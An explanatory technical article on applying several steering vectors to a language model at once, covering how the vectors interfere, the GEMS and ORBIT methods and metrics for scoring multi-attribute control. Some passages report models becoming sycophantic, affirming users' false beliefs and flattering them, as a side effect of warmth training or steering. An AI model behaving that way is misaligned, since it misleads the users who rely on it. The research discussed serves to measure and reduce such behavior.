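# Combining several steering vectors and the interference between them

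## What a steering vector is and what it means to combine several

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a developer adds to a language model's internal state while the model generates text, to push the text towards one attribute. An attribute can be any property of the output, such as its language, tone, length or a personality trait. The model's weights don't change, and the push stops when the developer stops adding the vector. Combining steering vectors means applying several of them during the same generation so that one reply shows several attributes.

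Most practical uses need several steering vectors at once. Suppose a health insurer in Berlin wants a chat assistant that replies in German, keeps it brief, and sounds warm without flattering the customer. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained five language models on warmly worded replies. They report in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* that the retrained models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. In their illustration, a user who feels low and thinks the Earth is flat gets sympathy and agreement. They changed the models' weights rather than using steering vectors, so the figure doesn't apply directly to steering. Still, an insurer that steers only for warmth may also get flattery, and has to steer against it separately.

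### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses the word "cat" as an example. A tokenizer replaces the word with an ID number, such as 1777, and the model looks up the vector for that number. Successive layers then transform the vector and mix in information from the other tokens in the text. A last step turns the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks a token, such as "sleeps", appends it to the text and runs again.

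Steering depends on how layers pass on their results. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector instead of replacing it. Each token therefore has a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, this total equals the token's original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Researchers say that a layer "reads from" the stream by taking weighted sums of its numbers and "writes to" the stream by adding to it. Whatever a layer adds stays in the total unless a later layer removes it.

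The value of the stream at one token and one layer is called an activation. It is a vector of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Every layer adds a vector to the stream, and steering adds another from outside the model. All later layers then take the altered total as their input.

### Making one vector and adding it

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used a simple early method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer for each, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. They then scaled the difference and added it to the model's activations while it continued a new prompt. Given "I hate you because", the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

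A single pair of prompts makes a noisy vector, since anything else that differs between the two prompts ends up in it. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. They took multiple-choice questions and gave each one to the model twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behavior and once by the letter of the answer that shows its opposite. The question is identical on both sides, so its content should largely drop out of the difference. With h(x) for the activation that the model produces on example x at the chosen layer, and N pairs of examples with (+) and without (−) the attribute, the vector is

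v = (1/N) Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

This is a mean-difference vector, and the practice of adding it goes by the name of contrastive activation addition, or CAA.

The recipe isn't tied to multiple-choice questions. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, built vectors for two of the insurer's wishes. Their German vector is the average activation on 260 German texts minus the average on 260 English ones. For brevity they took 540 prompts and compared each with a copy that ended in an instruction such as "Be concise". They recorded every activation at the last position before the model begins its answer. (They subtract one average from another, where Panickssery and colleagues average the differences. With equally many examples on each side the two come to the same thing.)

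The intervention itself is one line:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation before steering, h' is the activation after it, and α is the coefficient, which sets the strength. Suppose a residual stream had two numbers. If the activations average (3, 1) on prompts that ask for brevity and (1, 2) on the same prompts without the request, the brevity vector is (2, −1). Adding it with a coefficient of 0.5 changes an activation of (1, 4) to (2, 3.5). Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token position after the user's prompt, so the steering continues through the whole reply.

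A negative coefficient pushes the model in the opposite direction, which is how the insurer could ask for "not flattering". Panickssery and colleagues made several vectors, including one for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They asked a Llama 2 model about a plan to eat only dessert at every meal. With a coefficient of 2, the model called it a great idea, and with −2 it declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar and fat.

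Panickssery and colleagues limited the range of their coefficients because both human readers and a GPT-4 grader found that larger ones degraded the text. A coefficient's size also means little outside the model it is used on. Kang and colleagues scaled all their vectors to length 1 and still tried coefficients from 1 to 8 on Llama models and from 10 to 80 on Qwen models, because activations in the two families differ so much in size.

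Often the insurer could just write its wishes into the prompt. The reasons to use steering are finer control, since a coefficient can take any value, and a stronger effect. For most of the behaviors that Panickssery and colleagues tested, adding the vector shifted the model's behavior more than a system prompt alone did.

### Two ways to add several

Suppose the insurer, which now has a German vector and a brevity vector, has also made one for warmth and one for flattery. The easiest way to combine them is additive composition, which means applying several separately made steering vectors by plain addition, with no further training. It comes in two forms.

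In one, all the vectors go in at the same layer:

h' = h + Σ αᵢvᵢ

Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, describe this sum as the most natural extension of CAA to several attributes. For the insurer, the sum is h' = h + α₁v(German) + α₂v(brief) + α₃v(warm) − α₄v(flattering). The later layers receive only the total, with no label showing which part was for German and which for warmth.

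In the other form, each vector goes in at a layer of its own:

h'(lᵢ) = h(lᵢ) + αᵢvᵢ, for each attribute i at its layer lᵢ

Kang and colleagues give both forms, and they used this one on Llama-3.1-8B, with the language vector at layer 6 and the brevity vector at layer 14. The injections are separate, but the brevity vector is added to a stream that the language vector has already changed. By layer 14, that stream still contains the push toward German, unless some layer has removed it, along with everything the layers in between have computed in response to it.

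In one example, Kang and colleagues asked the model how vaccinations protect people and what herd immunity is, with the German and brevity vectors both active. The model answered in German in about a dozen words, but it made grammatical errors ("Kein Infektion" instead of "Keine Infektion") and left out herd immunity. They list the answer among their successes, and it is one on the two attributes they were steering. It is harder to tell whether the vectors interfered with each other, because the brevity vector alone might have caused the omission, and the German vector alone might have caused the same errors in a longer answer.

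Interference is any change in one vector's effect caused by applying another. Detecting it requires comparing the vectors' combined effect with the effect of each alone. Kang and colleagues describe the earlier evidence on simply adding vectors as mixed, since some studies found destructive interference and others found mild success.

### Why addition is the natural thing to try

The main theoretical support comes from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that attributes correspond to directions in activation space. On this view, sentiment has one direction and formality another, and the further an activation lies along a direction, the more strongly the attribute is present. Braun finds plenty of support for a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some features are approximately directions, but considers the strong version, in which all or nearly all of them are, almost certainly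 false for transformers. Steering needs only the weak version, as long as it holds for the attributes being steered.

If attributes are directions, the angle between two of them matters. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For vectors u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite ways. At 0 they are orthogonal, that is, at right angles. The toy brevity vector (2, −1) has a cosine similarity of 0 with (1, 2) and of −1 with (−4, 2). Orthogonal vectors are the convenient case for anyone who wants to combine attributes, because adding one of them leaves the activation's position along the other exactly where it was.

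The residual stream of GPT-2-XL, an older model, has 1,600 dimensions, so it has room for at most 1,600 directions that are all at right angles to one another. Under the superposition hypothesis, neural networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which requires some of the directions to overlap. Each layer includes a block of artificial neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers so far outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, and everything they pass on has to go through the stream.

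So some overlap is unavoidable across the full set of features, but any two particular attributes need not overlap much. Spaces of this size contain an enormous number of almost orthogonal directions, and the directions for German and brevity may well be such a pair.

Together, the two hypotheses make addition a sensible first attempt. If attributes are directions, adding two vectors moves the activation along both, and if the directions overlap only slightly, neither vector should disturb the other's effect much. The residual stream is itself a sum, so the model already performs this kind of operation. A developer with ten language vectors and a handful of tone vectors can also try any combination without further training.

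Turner and colleagues initially hoped for something more ambitious. They imagined a model trained on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. Such a model might have the mechanisms for both eloquence and mathematics, yet no prompt might ever produce eloquent mathematical prose, because no training text combined the two. They suggested that steering might activate both at once. They offered this as a conjecture to motivate the method, and adding vectors would have to achieve much more here than it does in producing a brief reply in German.

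### Three causes of interference

When the combination goes wrong, the fault can lie in the vectors, in the attributes, or in what the model does after the injection.

Two steering vectors overlap when their cosine similarity is not zero, so adding one also moves the activation forwards or backwards along the other. Anyone who has the vectors can measure this before the model generates any text.

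Two attributes are entangled when they are linked, in the training data or in the model itself, so that moving one moves the other. Braun uses the word for overlap instead, calling two feature directions entangled whenever they are not orthogonal. Keeping the two terms separate is useful because two steering vectors could in principle be orthogonal while the attributes they stand for remain linked.

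Adding steering vectors to the residual stream is a linear operation, but the layers after the injection perform nonlinear computations. These layers' response to two vectors together is therefore not the sum of their responses to each vector alone. The steered activation passes through many of these computations before it affects a word.

These causes can occur together, and they can produce the same behavior. Suppose the insurer's assistant answers in brief, correct German but still flatters the customer. The warmth vector may overlap with the flattery vector the insurer is trying to subtract, warmth and flattery may be linked in the model, or the later layers may respond to the four vectors together in a way that they don't respond to any one alone. Making the vectors orthogonal would remove the overlap but might not affect the other two causes.

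## What happens when vectors are summed at one layer

A developer who knows the angles between several steering vectors can work out on paper how their overlap changes the push on each attribute. Let u₁, u₂ and so on be steering vectors of length 1, with coefficients α₁, α₂ and so on. Their sum is s = Σ αⱼuⱼ. The distance that this sum moves an activation along one direction uᵢ is the dot product s · uᵢ. A unit vector's dot product with itself is 1, and its dot product with another unit vector uⱼ is their cosine similarity, cᵢⱼ. So

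push along uᵢ = αᵢ + Σ αⱼcᵢⱼ, summed over all j ≠ i

The first term is the push the developer chose for this attribute. The other terms come from vectors the developer added for other reasons.

Suppose the insurer wants brief, expert-sounding replies and gives each vector a coefficient of 4. If the two vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.45, cancellation reduces each attribute's effective coefficient to 4 + 4 × (−0.45) = 2.2, a little over half of what the insurer intended. If the insurer instead combines a casual tone with empathy, and those vectors have a cosine similarity of +0.46, each effective coefficient rises to 5.84, which may degrade the text even if 4 did not.

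The insurer could raise the coefficients to make up for the cancellation. With a coefficient of 7.3 on both vectors (4 divided by 0.55), each attribute gets its push of 4 again. But the sum now has a length of 7.6, whereas two orthogonal vectors would deliver the same pushes with a length of 5.7. Tuning gets harder with more attributes, since changing one vector's coefficient also changes the push on every attribute whose vector overlaps with that vector. Ghasemi and colleagues describe this tuning as a search that scales poorly.

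### When one vector is longer

Mean-difference vectors don't have length 1, so the developer has to multiply each coefficient in the formula by the length of its vector. Suppose the expert vector has length 2.8, the brevity vector has length 1, their cosine similarity is −0.45 and both coefficients are 1. The activation then moves 2.8 − 0.45 = 2.35 along the expert direction and 1 − 2.8 × 0.45 = −0.26 along the brevity direction, so it moves away from brevity despite the added brevity vector. At this angle and with equal coefficients, the shorter vector's effect is reversed whenever the other vector is more than about 2.2 times as long.

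The example is artificial, but its numbers come from real models. Ghasemi and colleagues measured the two cosines between tone vectors in Llama-3.2-3B, and 2.8 is the largest length ratio they report for a separate set of trait vectors at an earlier layer.

Braun explains why the lengths differ so much. The activation differences from single pairs of examples have similar lengths across datasets, but when they point in different directions, they cancel in the average and the resulting vector is short. A short vector is therefore a sign that the examples give inconsistent directions for the attribute, so plain addition gives the least weight to the attribute whose direction is least certain. Scaling every vector to length 1, as Kang and colleagues did, stops the long ones from dominating but also amplifies the noise in the short ones.

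### How long the sum gets

The squared length of the sum is

‖s‖² = Σ αᵢ² + 2 Σ αᵢαⱼcᵢⱼ, with the second sum over all pairs

For k unit vectors with the same coefficient α and the same cosine c between every pair, this becomes

‖s‖ = α √(k + k(k − 1)c)

With α = 1, the lengths are as follows.

| Number of vectors | c = 0 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
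| 5 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 9.1 |

When steering vectors of equal length are orthogonal, the length of their sum grows with the square root of their number. If their cosine similarities are high, it grows almost in proportion to their number. Negative cosine similarities shorten the sum. For example, three vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of −0.5 between each pair add up to zero.

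A steering vector's length matters relative to the length of the activation it is added to. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) found that activation length grows roughly exponentially with depth in every model tested, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. *GEMS* (Deng, 2026) measured activation lengths of 9.3 at layer 9 and 84.7 at the last layer of a 32-layer Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. A steering vector of length 5 would be more than half as long as the activation at layer 9 but only about 6% as long as the one at the last layer.

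### Why real attribute vectors overlap

Interference would be small if attribute vectors pointed in random directions. If we choose axes in d dimensions so that a fixed unit vector lies along the first, its cosine with a random unit vector is the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of the random vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d, and the typical cosine has a size of about 1/√d. For a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. Adding one such vector with a coefficient of 4 would therefore change the stream's component along another by about 0.06.

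Actual steering vectors are much further from orthogonal than random directions are. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports cosines from −0.55 (neuroticism) to +0.37 (openness) between the vector for agreeableness and those for the other four Big Five personality traits. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) reports cosines between 0.32 and 0.64, across five models, for the vectors for running code, searching and asking the user a question. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) made emotion vectors for Moshi, a speech model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. At one layer, the vectors for anger and happiness had a cosine of 0.69, more than forty times the typical value for random directions.

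*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes the same comparison for subspaces, each of which contains every combination of a few directions. In a stream with 5,120 dimensions, two random four-dimensional subspaces have an average overlap of 0.00078 on a scale from 0 to 1. The subspaces for a persona, computed separately in subject areas such as medicine and code, had an overlap of 0.513, about 657 times as much. One would hope for a high overlap here, since the same kind of contrast recurs in different subjects. Still, the result shows that random directions are a poor guide to the directions models use.

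Some of the overlap comes from how researchers make the vectors. Suppose a developer has average activations for three unrelated attributes and subtracts the same baseline from each. If the three averages and the baseline are all equally long and at right angles to one another, any two of the resulting vectors have a cosine of exactly 0.5, because both contain the subtracted baseline. Vectors can also overlap because they were built from recordings of the same speakers. Kuli built the emotion vectors from ten speakers, then rebuilt them so that the two vectors in each comparison came from different speakers. About a third of the apparent similarity between emotions disappeared.

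A mean-difference vector also tends to contain more than the attribute it is named for. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) split a vector for unsafe answers into component directions and found that some of them were related to refusing requests. Two vectors made for different purposes will overlap if both contain a refusal-related component.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) shows how much of the similarity between vectors a common component can account for. The paper compares vectors from a "teacher" model with vectors from a "student" trained on its output, over several traits. Subtracting the part common to all traits left teacher and student vectors for different traits with cosines near 0, while those for the same trait remained very similar. The near-zero values are partly an artefact, since subtracting a shared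 average pushes the remaining cosines to around zero or below. The high similarity within each trait is better evidence that the vectors also contain a part specific to that trait.

But removing the common part can also weaken a vector's intended effect. In Kuli's experiment, a single direction accounted for 61 to 64% of the combined squared length of the four emotion vectors (anger, happiness, surprise and sadness). When Kuli removed that direction completely, the anger vector nearly stopped working, and a classifier's average score for anger in the steered speech fell from 0.18 to 0.02. Anger, happiness and surprise are all high-arousal emotions, and the direction they share seems to carry part of what makes speech sound angry.

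### Three overlapping vectors in a small model

Deng's preprint is the most detailed attempt to find out why a sum of vectors breaks a model. Nearly all its measurements come from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Deng made three vectors, for empathy, accountability and minimalism, each from a single statement, and subtracted the same baseline prompt each time, a memo from a chief executive about a cancelled project. The vectors' pairwise cosines were between 0.74 and 0.87. The shared baseline probably explains a good part of that similarity, and the style of the statements may also contribute, since all three are lofty maxims about confession and failure.

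Deng added all three vectors at each of the twelve layers from 9 to 20 and raised the strength in steps. Deng measured the damage by perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between, so lower is better. It was 15 without steering, 22 at a strength of 0.05, 100 at 0.1 and more than 80,000 at 0.3.

To find the cause, Deng set the strength to 0.5, well into the collapse, and examined the model's activations on the memo prompt. Their length peaked at layer 18, at 3.4 times its normal value. The most likely next token changed from "we", with a probability of 43%, to "self", with a probability of 11%. Deng also measured the cosine similarity between the last layer's activation and each vector. It was between 0.64 and 0.66 when the vectors were injected one at a time, but only between 0.38 and 0.43 when all three were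 injected together.

Deng concludes that there were two independent problems. Repeated addition made the activations too long, pushing them outside the range that occurred in training. The vectors also weakened one another because they overlapped, so the part they share accumulated while the part unique to each was lost.

The overlap explanation doesn't fit the alignment figures. If each pair of three unit vectors has a cosine of c, the cosine between each vector and their sum is √((1 + 2c)/3). For c = 0.8 this is 0.93, so each vector lies close to the sum. If the last activation had aligned with the sum as well as it did with a single vector, at a cosine of 0.65, its cosine with each of the three should have been about 0.65 × 0.93 = 0.6. Deng measured about 0.4. Three orthogonal vectors would have given 0.65 × 0.58 = 0.38, which is closer to the measured values.

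Something other than overlap must therefore have contributed, possibly the total strength of the vectors. If each vector was added at the same strength as when used alone, their sum was about 2.8 times as long as a single vector, and Deng reports no run with a single vector at that strength. The layer of measurement may also have contributed. Deng gives the cosines between the vectors at layers 10, 14 and 19 but measures alignment at layer 31, where the three directions may overlap less. All these measurements come from one prompt.

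By layer 20, the activation's length had grown from 20 to 68, an increase of 48. If each vector has length 1, as Deng defines it, twelve injections of three vectors at a strength of 0.5 can add at most 18. At least 30 would then have to come from the model's own layers responding to the altered stream.

It's also unclear whether length causes the damage. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested single vectors at one layer in seven models. When they added a vector and then shrank the activation back to its original length, the model behaved much as it did without the shrinking. Most transformers rescale the stream before each layer processes it, which may be part of the reason. They also turned activations sharply towards a vector, to a cosine of 0.7. In that test, letting the length grow by 20% instead of keeping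 it fixed cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, with little change in the steering effect.

Kuli's control experiment provides similar evidence. Random vectors of the same length as the emotion vectors left Moshi's speech almost as intelligible as before, while the emotion vectors made it noticeably harder to understand. Length grows far less in these experiments than in Deng's, so tripling it may well be harmful in itself. But they suggest that the direction of the added vector matters at least as much as length.

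### The GEMS method and its ablation

Deng's remedy, GEMS, changes plain addition in four ways. First, it makes the vectors orthogonal to one another and to the model's own signal, separately for each token. Second, it keeps the length of that signal constant. Third, it adds the vectors only to the output of the attention block, the half of each layer that brings in information from other tokens, and not to that of the feed-forward block, where, according to Deng, the model's factual knowledge is stored. Fourth, it applies the vectors most strongly at layer 14 and more weakly towards layers 9 and 20.

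The length rule is a weighted sum. Let a be the attention output, â its direction, and e₁, e₂, e₃ the orthogonal vectors. Before the fading across layers, the new output is

a' = ‖a‖ (w₀â + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃), with w₀² + w₁² + w₂² + w₃² = 1

Because the squared weights add up to 1 and the directions are orthogonal, a' has the same length as a. Deng used weights of 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04 for the three vectors, which leaves a weight of 0.989 for the original direction.

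The main test was arithmetic. Deng gave an instruction-tuned version of the model the first 50 problems of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, while steering it for empathy, accountability and minimalism. These qualities are unrelated to the answers, so a harmless method should not change the score.

| Configuration | Correct out of 50 |
|---|---|
| No steering | 46 |
| GEMS, three vectors | 49 |
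| GEMS without orthogonalization | 46 |
| GEMS at equal strength in all twelve layers | 48 |
| GEMS applied to the whole layer output | 2 |
| Plain addition | 2 |

Fifty problems are enough to distinguish a score of 49 from a score of 2, but too few to distinguish 49 from 46. On the three problems that separate GEMS from the unsteered model, the unsteered model got stuck in a loop and ran out of its 8,000 tokens. Even if steering made no difference, three such problems would all favor the same side a quarter of the time. Deng's result of 98% for GEMS and 92% for the unsteered model therefore supports only the claim that GEMS did no harm. The change in perplexity is consistent with that claim, since it rose by 2.2% under GEMS and by 4.5% without orthogonalization.

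Orthogonalization evidently had little to do with preventing the collapse. It did affect the balance between the vectors, by an amount close to what their overlap predicts. With cosines like those at layer 14, the push along the first vector should be about 1.8 times as large without orthogonalization as with it, because the other two vectors add to it. Deng measured ratios between 1.8 and 1.9 in the layers after the injection. Deng also read the outputs and found that without orthogonalization they stayed grammatical but drifted into jargon, with one direction dominating the others.

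Deng says that keeping the length constant and modifying only the attention output prevent collapse. The ablation only partly supports this, because no run removes only the length rule. The run that modified the whole layer output collapsed even though it kept the length constant. That run probably also steered much more strongly, since the weights are fractions of the vector being modified, and the whole layer output is usually a much longer vector than one attention output.

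Strength is also a problem for the main comparison, because Deng doesn't compare GEMS with plain addition at strengths where both shift the output equally. At layer 30, GEMS had raised the activations' cosines with the three memo vectors by only 0.07 to 0.10 on average, and plain addition was fairly mild at the lowest setting of the sweep. Some of GEMS's stability may come from weaker steering.

The gentle push affected the output for most of the vectors. Deng found the 50 tokens that each vector promoted most on its own, then checked whether they still became more likely when all three vectors were applied together. Across two scenarios with three vectors each, they did for five of the six vectors. The exception was empathy in the memo scenario. Its tokens became more likely on 58% of the prompts, too few to rule out chance, even though empathy had the largest weight of the three. Deng also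 tried GEMS on three other models with 3 to 31 billion parameters, but judged those results only by reading the generated text.

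## How to tell whether several attributes were controlled at once

An average score over several attributes can rise while one of them falls, so the average alone can't show that all of them were controlled. Ghasemi and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-3B for the best practices for sustainable living while adding three vectors, for a casual, a cautious and an empathetic tone. GPT-4o-mini rated each reply from 0 to 10 on each tone. Compared with the unsteered reply, the casual score rose from 3 to 7 and the empathetic score from 4 to 5, but the cautious score fell from 6 to 4. The average rose from 4.33 to 5.33.

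### Harmonic mean

Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, use the harmonic mean instead. For n scores it is

H = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

Scores of 90 and 10 have the same average as two scores of 50, but their harmonic mean is 2 / (1/90 + 1/10) = 18 instead of 50. A low score has a large reciprocal, so it dominates the sum in the denominator, and a high score elsewhere can't make up for it. For most attributes, Gurgurov and colleagues also include a relevance score, which measures whether the reply still answers the question.

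The harmonic mean uses the scores themselves rather than their change from the unsteered model. If the model scores 95 for seriousness before steering, a seriousness vector that has no effect will still appear to have produced that 95. Papers therefore need to report the unsteered scores as well.

Scoring each attribute over a whole set of replies can also hide whether the attributes occur in the same reply. Suppose half of the insurer's replies are long and in German, and the other half are brief and in English. Each attribute succeeds on 50% of replies, so the harmonic mean is 50%, but the share of replies that are both brief and in German is 0%. Gurgurov and colleagues appear to compute the harmonic mean over whole sets of replies, which would miss this.

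### Geometric gain and its companions

Ghasemi and colleagues score changes rather than levels. Let Δₖ be the steered score minus the unsteered score on attribute k. With K attributes, the geometric gain is

G = ±(|Δ₁| × |Δ₂| × … × |Δ_K|)^(1/K)

The geometric gain is positive if every attribute improved and negative otherwise. For example, changes of +4 and −0.1 average +1.95, but their geometric gain is −√(4 × 0.1) = −0.63. A tiny constant is added to each change so that its logarithm can be taken.

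They report two simpler measures as well. The fraction improved is the share of targeted attributes that went up, averaged over replies, and the smallest improvement is the change in whichever attribute did worst. Here is how the measures treat some invented pairs of changes:

| Changes | Average | Geometric gain | Fraction improved | Smallest improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2, +2 | +2 | +2 | 100% | +2 |
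| +4, +0.1 | +2.05 | +0.63 | 100% | +0.1 |
| +4, −0.1 | +1.95 | −0.63 | 50% | −0.1 |
| +0.1, −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 50% | −0.1 |
| +4, −4 | 0 | −4 | 50% | −4 |
| −4, −4 | −4 | −4 | 0% | −4 |

The geometric gain jumps from −0.63 to +0.63 when the weaker attribute moves from −0.1 to +0.1. A difference of 0.2 on a 10-point scale may well be noise in the ratings, so noise can make the gain positive or negative.

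Negative values are also hard to interpret. Once the sign is negative, a large success on one attribute makes the score worse, so changes of +4 and −0.1 score worse than +0.1 and −0.1. Raising one attribute by 4 and lowering the other by 4 scores the same as lowering both by 4. The smallest improvement is never made worse by a success, but it also gives those last two cases the same score, because it depends only on the worst attribute.

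Averaging the geometric gain over many combinations of attributes can again hide losses on some combinations behind gains on others. For three tones on Llama-3.2-3B, ORBIT's average gain is only +0.02, its smallest improvement is −0.99, and 48% of the targeted tones improved. Ghasemi and colleagues, who developed ORBIT, nonetheless take its positive gains as confirmation that all the targeted attributes improved together.

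Their figures are also inconsistent. With one attribute, the geometric gain, the smallest improvement and the change in the average score should be equal. For plain addition of a single tone vector in the same model, they are 2.52, 2.45 and 1.95, presumably because they come from different replies or different ways of averaging. The fraction improved for ORBIT on pairs of personality traits is 57% in the paper's text and 81% in its table. Small differences between methods on these measures therefore don't mean much.

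### Sensitivity and range

All of these measures apply to a single setting of the coefficients. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) measures how attribute A changes as the coefficient of attribute B varies.

They give the model a question with two possible answers, A and B, one of which shows the behavior. The model computes a raw number for each token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The score is the logit of the letter for the answer that shows the behavior minus the logit of the other letter, averaged over questions. For each question, this difference is the natural logarithm of the odds between the two letters, so 0 means even odds and 1.1 means odds of about 3 to 1 in favor of the behavior.

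Sensitivity is the standard deviation of attribute A's score as B's coefficient varies from −2 to 2 and A's stays fixed, averaged over A's settings. Range is the difference between A's highest and lowest scores as A's coefficient moves from −1 to +1 and B's is held at −1 or +1. Lower sensitivity and higher range are better.

Suppose the insurer gets these scores for warmth:

| Warmth coefficient | Flattery at −1 | Flattery at 0 | Flattery at +1 |
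|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| +1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The sensitivity, which is the standard deviation of each row, is 0.82 in every row, and the range is 4 in every column. The flattery vector moves the warmth score up and down, but the insurer keeps full control over warmth and could correct for the shift with a different warmth coefficient. If the scores in the last column ran only from 2.5 to 3, a range of 0.5, the warmth coefficient would hardly change the score there.

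Neither sensitivity nor range is reliable alone. Two vectors with no effect have a perfect sensitivity of 0, and any method that steers more weakly tends to look less sensitive. The range ignores direction, so a warmth vector that makes replies colder can score as well as one that makes them warmer.

### Which runs a test needs

A test for interference has to include each vector alone. Ogasawara and colleagues give a good example, using Llama 2 and two of the insurer's attributes. They subtracted a vector for flattery (which they call sycophancy), added one for warmth, and measured the percentage of questions on which the model preferred the flattering or the warm answer.

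| Vectors applied | Flattering answers | Warm answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Flattery subtracted | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Warmth added | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both | 51.5 | 30.0 |

With only the first and last rows, it would seem that the two vectors had cancelled and wiped out the warmth vector's effect. The middle rows suggest otherwise. Subtracting flattery was enough to bring warmth down to 26.5. The warmth vector added 4.5 points alone and 3.5 points on top of the other vector, so it was weak from the start and lost little. (The scores all fall on half points, which suggests about 200 questions. If so, the lost point is two questions.)

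A test of three or more vectors should also include each pair, since otherwise nobody can tell which two conflict. The insurer could run all 16 combinations of its four attributes, including the unsteered model. Ten attributes give 1,024 combinations, but only 45 of those are pairs.

A prompt-only baseline shows whether steering works better than simply asking the model for the attributes. Gurgurov and colleagues append a sentence to the question, such as "Respond in German, humorously." Across nine models, prompting scored 72 on average for a language combined with a behavior, while plain addition of the steering vectors scored 50. Ghasemi and colleagues compare ORBIT with an unsteered model and other steering methods, but not with prompting.

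They don't test random vectors either. A random vector of the same length as the real one shows how much of an effect comes from pushing the activations at all, as in Kuli's experiment with emotional speech. The same control can help explain interference. If the brevity vector works less well when the insurer adds the German vector, the insurer can replace the German vector with a random one of equal length. If the brevity vector loses just as much of its effect, the size of the push is the likely cause, and changing the angle between the two vectors probably won't help.

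Coherence needs its own score because an incoherent reply can still score highly on the attributes. When Ghasemi and colleagues added vectors for humor and sycophancy to Llama-3.1-8B at different layers, the attribute score peaked at 6.1 out of 10 at layer 16, but coherence at that layer had dropped to 50 out of 100 and the replies were mostly gibberish. Comparisons between methods should therefore use settings with similar coherence. For the methods they compare with ORBIT, Ghasemi and colleagues search for the largest coefficient at which replies remain coherent.

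Their coherence judge scores grammar, consistency and whether the reply responds to the question. Its instructions exclude factual correctness, so a fluent but false answer about vaccinations could get full marks. General-knowledge tests can catch some of the damage steering does to accuracy. On four such tests, Gurgurov and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 70.7% without steering, 62.3% with one vector and 41.6% with two added together.

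### Answer letters or free text

Scoring by logits takes little compute, gives repeatable and fine-grained results, and needs no second model to interpret the reply. But it measures a preference between two letters, often on the same kind of question that supplied the steering vector, rather than the quality of the whole replies that the insurer's customers will read.

The two methods of scoring can disagree badly. Ogasawara and colleagues repeated their range test on free text, with GPT-5-mini rating each behavior from 0 to 10, and call the results roughly similar. That holds for their main comparison, between plain addition and their orthogonalized method. It doesn't hold for a third method, which sets the activation's position along a vector to a chosen value instead of adding a fixed amount. With the second behavior held at −1, the average ranges over the same six pairings were:

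| Method | Range in logits | Range in judge's ratings (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 1.6 | 1.95 |
| Setting the position | 3.2 | 0.09 |

The method with twice the range in logits had almost no effect on the ratings. In the most extreme pairing, its 7.3-logit range corresponds to multiplying the odds of the matching letter by about 1,500, but the judge's average rating moved by only 0.03 points. The judge rated only whether the behavior was present, so we can't tell from these figures whether the replies were unaffected or too damaged to show any behavior.

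### How far the judges agree

Another language model usually scores the replies for tone or personality, and the usual check on its scores is to have a second model rate the same replies. To identify the reply's language, Gurgurov and colleagues use an ordinary language-identification program.

Ghasemi and colleagues rescored all their personality-trait results for one model with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its ratings correlated with GPT-4o-mini's at 0.775 for the attributes and 0.860 for coherence. Both judges ranked the steering methods in the same order for two and three attributes, but ORBIT and plain addition swapped places for one attribute. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the exact scores. A geometric gain is less reliable than either if a difference of a tenth of a point could change its sign.

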